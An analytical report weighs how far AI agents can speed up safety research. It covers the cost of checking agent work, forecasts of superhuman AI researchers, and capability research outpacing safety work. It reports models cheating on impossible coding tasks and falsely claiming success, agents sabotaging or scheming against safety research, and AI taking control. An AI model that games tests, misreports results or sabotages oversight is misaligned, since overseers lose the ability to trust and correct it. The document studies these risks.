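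Rerunning a published paper's code easily meets the condition, because agents can nearly always get the code to run and comparing the output with the paper is quick. Designing evaluations doesn't meet it yet, at least at METR, where staff found none of the models' designs useful. If p is close to zero, reading the designs takes more time than it saves, even if it takes only half an hour.

The formula also leaves out work that nobody would otherwise have done. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers often want to know how a research direction would turn out with a given amount of compute, or which details of a method matter most. Many of these questions go unanswered because finding out takes a lot of effort. An agent could run the experiments, and the expert would weigh the time she spends checking them against the value of the answer.

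Cotra sees the same tradeoff for AI research as a whole. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that checking everything AIs do slows the work down, while relying on them without checking gives them the power to take over.

### Errors that nobody catches

So far the calculation assumes that the expert's check always gives the right answer. If she accepts a bad result, she saves the time she would have spent redoing the task but pays for the mistake later. Let u be the probability that the agent's result is wrong and she accepts it, and let L be the number of hours the mistake eventually costs:

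average saving = pH − V − u(L − H)

In the example with three hours of checking, she saved five hours. If she misses one bad result in ten, u is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If a missed mistake then wastes 100 hours, her average saving falls to 0.8 hours, and if it wastes 200 hours, she loses 4.2 hours on average. Experts make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would count only the extra mistakes caused by using the agent.

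For some safety research, no number of hours is a sensible value for L, because the result helps a company decide whether to release a model. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people judge whether the next one is safe. Their paper is about the risk that this research looks convincing but contains mistakes nobody has noticed. This is less obvious than the other ways the plan could fail, which are that the agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a way to make the next generation safe. In the latter case, people would at least know.

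Combining many test results can make a model look much safer than it is if the tests share an assumption. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption, and there is a 5% chance that the assumption is wrong in a way that lets any model pass, the chance is about 5%. Agents can produce many tests, and tests from copies of one model are more likely to share assumptions. Nobody has a good method for measuring how much those assumptions overlap.

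Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the mistakes agents make today are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check. They cite AI developers' tests of their own models as an early sign. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

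Standard checks can fail on scored work too. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues kept a second test set of unfamiliar questions, which should expose a method that relies on quirks of the data. But in mathematics and programming, methods that exploited shortcuts also did well on those questions. Wen and colleagues now recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets, which makes V larger.

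### How much of safety research agents could take on

Wen and colleagues say that automating research with a gradable outcome is already practical. They argue that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement. Agents could take over the well-specified problems, and people would spend more time designing evaluations. Wen and colleagues also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers train agents on problems that have no score. Their experiment supports much less than that, since the method they tried on a production model made no measurable difference.

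They also worry less than most about agents' lack of research taste. Like Leike, they think trying many different directions might work just as well, though this again works only if the good attempts are easy to identify.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up narrow, measurable work such as making AI systems more efficient. They doubt that this will speed up research as a whole, and warn that some obstacles only become visible once earlier ones are gone. For example, few people foresaw how much good training environments for reinforcement learning would matter until developers needed them. But Kapoor and Narayanan call their findings tentative and say that targeted training or better scaffolds might overcome the agents' weaknesses.

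Both groups agree that agents can do useful work when there is a good way to score it. They disagree about how much research people can turn into work that can be scored. In safety research, it is fairly easy to build a score for how well a model resists jailbreaks, but much harder to build one for whether it would behave well in a situation that no test could reproduce.

Carlsmith asks what it would take to reach a more ambitious goal, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. People would have to be able to evaluate its work, and the AI would have to be trying to do the work well. A scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, could sabotage the research. Good evaluation would catch some of this sabotage, along with honest mistakes. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success but many ways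 to fail, including running out of time.

Critics are more doubtful. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen argues that human oversight breaks down when agents do research at scale, which could cause an irreversible alignment failure. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches but think neither is ready. Developers could train agents on tasks people can check and hope they also do good work on tasks people can't check, though nobody could confirm this directly. Or developers could split a hard judgement into parts that people can check, but someone would still have to combine the overlapping pieces of evidence.

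These objections apply most strongly to letting agents decide whether a model is safe. They apply less to having an agent run an experiment that a person designs and interprets, though Bowkis and colleagues note that even then the agent makes many small choices that affect the conclusion.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Agents can already do some useful safety work, so forecasts are useful for estimating when they might handle longer and messier projects, and how long people will have such agents before far more capable systems arrive. If agents double the output of a ten-person safety team, the team gains 90 person-months of work over nine months, or 360 over three years.

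The simplest forecast extends METR's trend. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about 2.06 doublings (log₂(167/40)). That is about seven months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 14 if it doubles every seven months, as it did when METR first published the trend. Counting from November 2026, that puts a one-month horizon in July 2027 or early 2028.

The starting point is uncertain too, so the table also uses both ends of the 17- to 92-hour range that follows from ErnestScribbler's analysis.

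| Horizon in November 2026 | Wait for 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Wait for 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 12 months | 23 months |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| 92 hours | 3 months | 6 months |

All of these figures are for a 50% chance of success. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, an agent that succeeds at month-long tasks 80% of the time would come eight months later at the faster rate and 16 months later at the slower one.

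The arithmetic also assumes that the trend continues and that METR's tasks represent the work in question. An agent could reach a time horizon of 167 hours on self-contained software tasks and still reject its best idea after one bad experiment, as the agents in the shadow evaluation did. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons "huge". They say it is unclear which finite horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers.

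### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

In November 2026, Cotra made a forecast from METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the main steps. About a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on research to a doubling of its pace. At the new pace, the same amount of progress takes six months and doubles the pace again. The next doubling takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks:

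6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Taken literally, the extrapolation implies that AI would become infinitely capable within a year. Cotra calls it naive and expects progress to hit limits on software efficiency, but she thinks those limits are very far away. She concludes that smooth acceleration would produce extreme superintelligence within a year.

The answer depends heavily on her assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of progress. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much progress as the last, the next would take nine months and the whole series would take three years. If each took twice as much, the pace would double once a year and the series would never end. Nobody has measured this ratio, and one observed doubling isn't enough to estimate it.

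The starting figure is also uncertain. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Still, the estimate surprised people who study this closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to Häggström, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

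### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, and its dates have since moved both later and earlier. That December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%.

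Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, then moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update changed little. At that point he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point where a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

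In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the date again less than three months later. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change.

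They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on which research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
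| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most of them rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic or on Anthropic's own figures, so one misleading set of data would shift several dates. The earliest date also depends on selecting the few model runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave this less than a 4% chance. Selecting those runs gives a reasonable forecast only if the model accurately predicts what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

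Others have reacted very differently to the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

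*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, anticipated this kind of disagreement. It describes a July 2025 workshop where experts could not agree whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They had different assumptions about how AI research works, so CSET concluded that new data might not settle the matter.

The recent record of AI forecasts gives some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected slower progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well. But progress was fast in that period, and the record doesn't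 test predictions of runaway progress.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met this goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

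METR's results make the announcement plausible, because a horizon of about a working week includes many tasks that take a few days. But the definition doesn't set a minimum success rate for the intern. Naam's figures put the 80% horizon on OpenAI employees' real work at 16 minutes, so a researcher can't assume the system will finish a two-day task. FutureSearch, which uses AI to make forecasts, gave the announcement only a 43% chance of meeting a stricter definition that requires the intern to be autonomous.

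OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Such an intern could help a safety team with experiments now. The March 2028 target is for a system that could do more of the research itself. That date is later than most of the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman researcher.

Google DeepMind is further from its own thresholds. FutureSearch notes that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for both automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached.

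### Whether capability research speeds up more

OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. The two jobs share many skills, since an agent that can debug a training run can do so for capability or safety research. But these skills may save more time in capability research.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so they train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Customers provide another clear test, because they stop paying for a product that doesn't work. Alignment researchers have only indirect tests. Mistakes in capability research are also easier to recover from, because a company that wastes money on a failed training run can try again.

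Lermen reaches the same conclusion and adds that capability gains compound, since better models do better capability research. Better models could also help safety research, parts of which have equally quick feedback. In Anthropic's August experiment, for instance, agents could test a new defence against jailbreaks after about half an hour of training. The imbalance is therefore likely to be smallest for well-understood failures and largest for questions about how a much more capable model would behave.

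Agents can speed up safety research and still leave it behind capability research if they speed up capability research more. Suppose a company's next model and the safety work it requires would each take a year without AI, and that agents do three quarters of the capability work and half of the safety work, in both cases ten times faster than people would. The model is ready after 3.9 months and the safety work after 6.6. Agents have cut the time the safety work takes by 45%, but it now finishes nearly three months after the model. The company could hold back the model until then, or it could move people and computing to the safety project, which would help only if more people could share the half that agents can't do.
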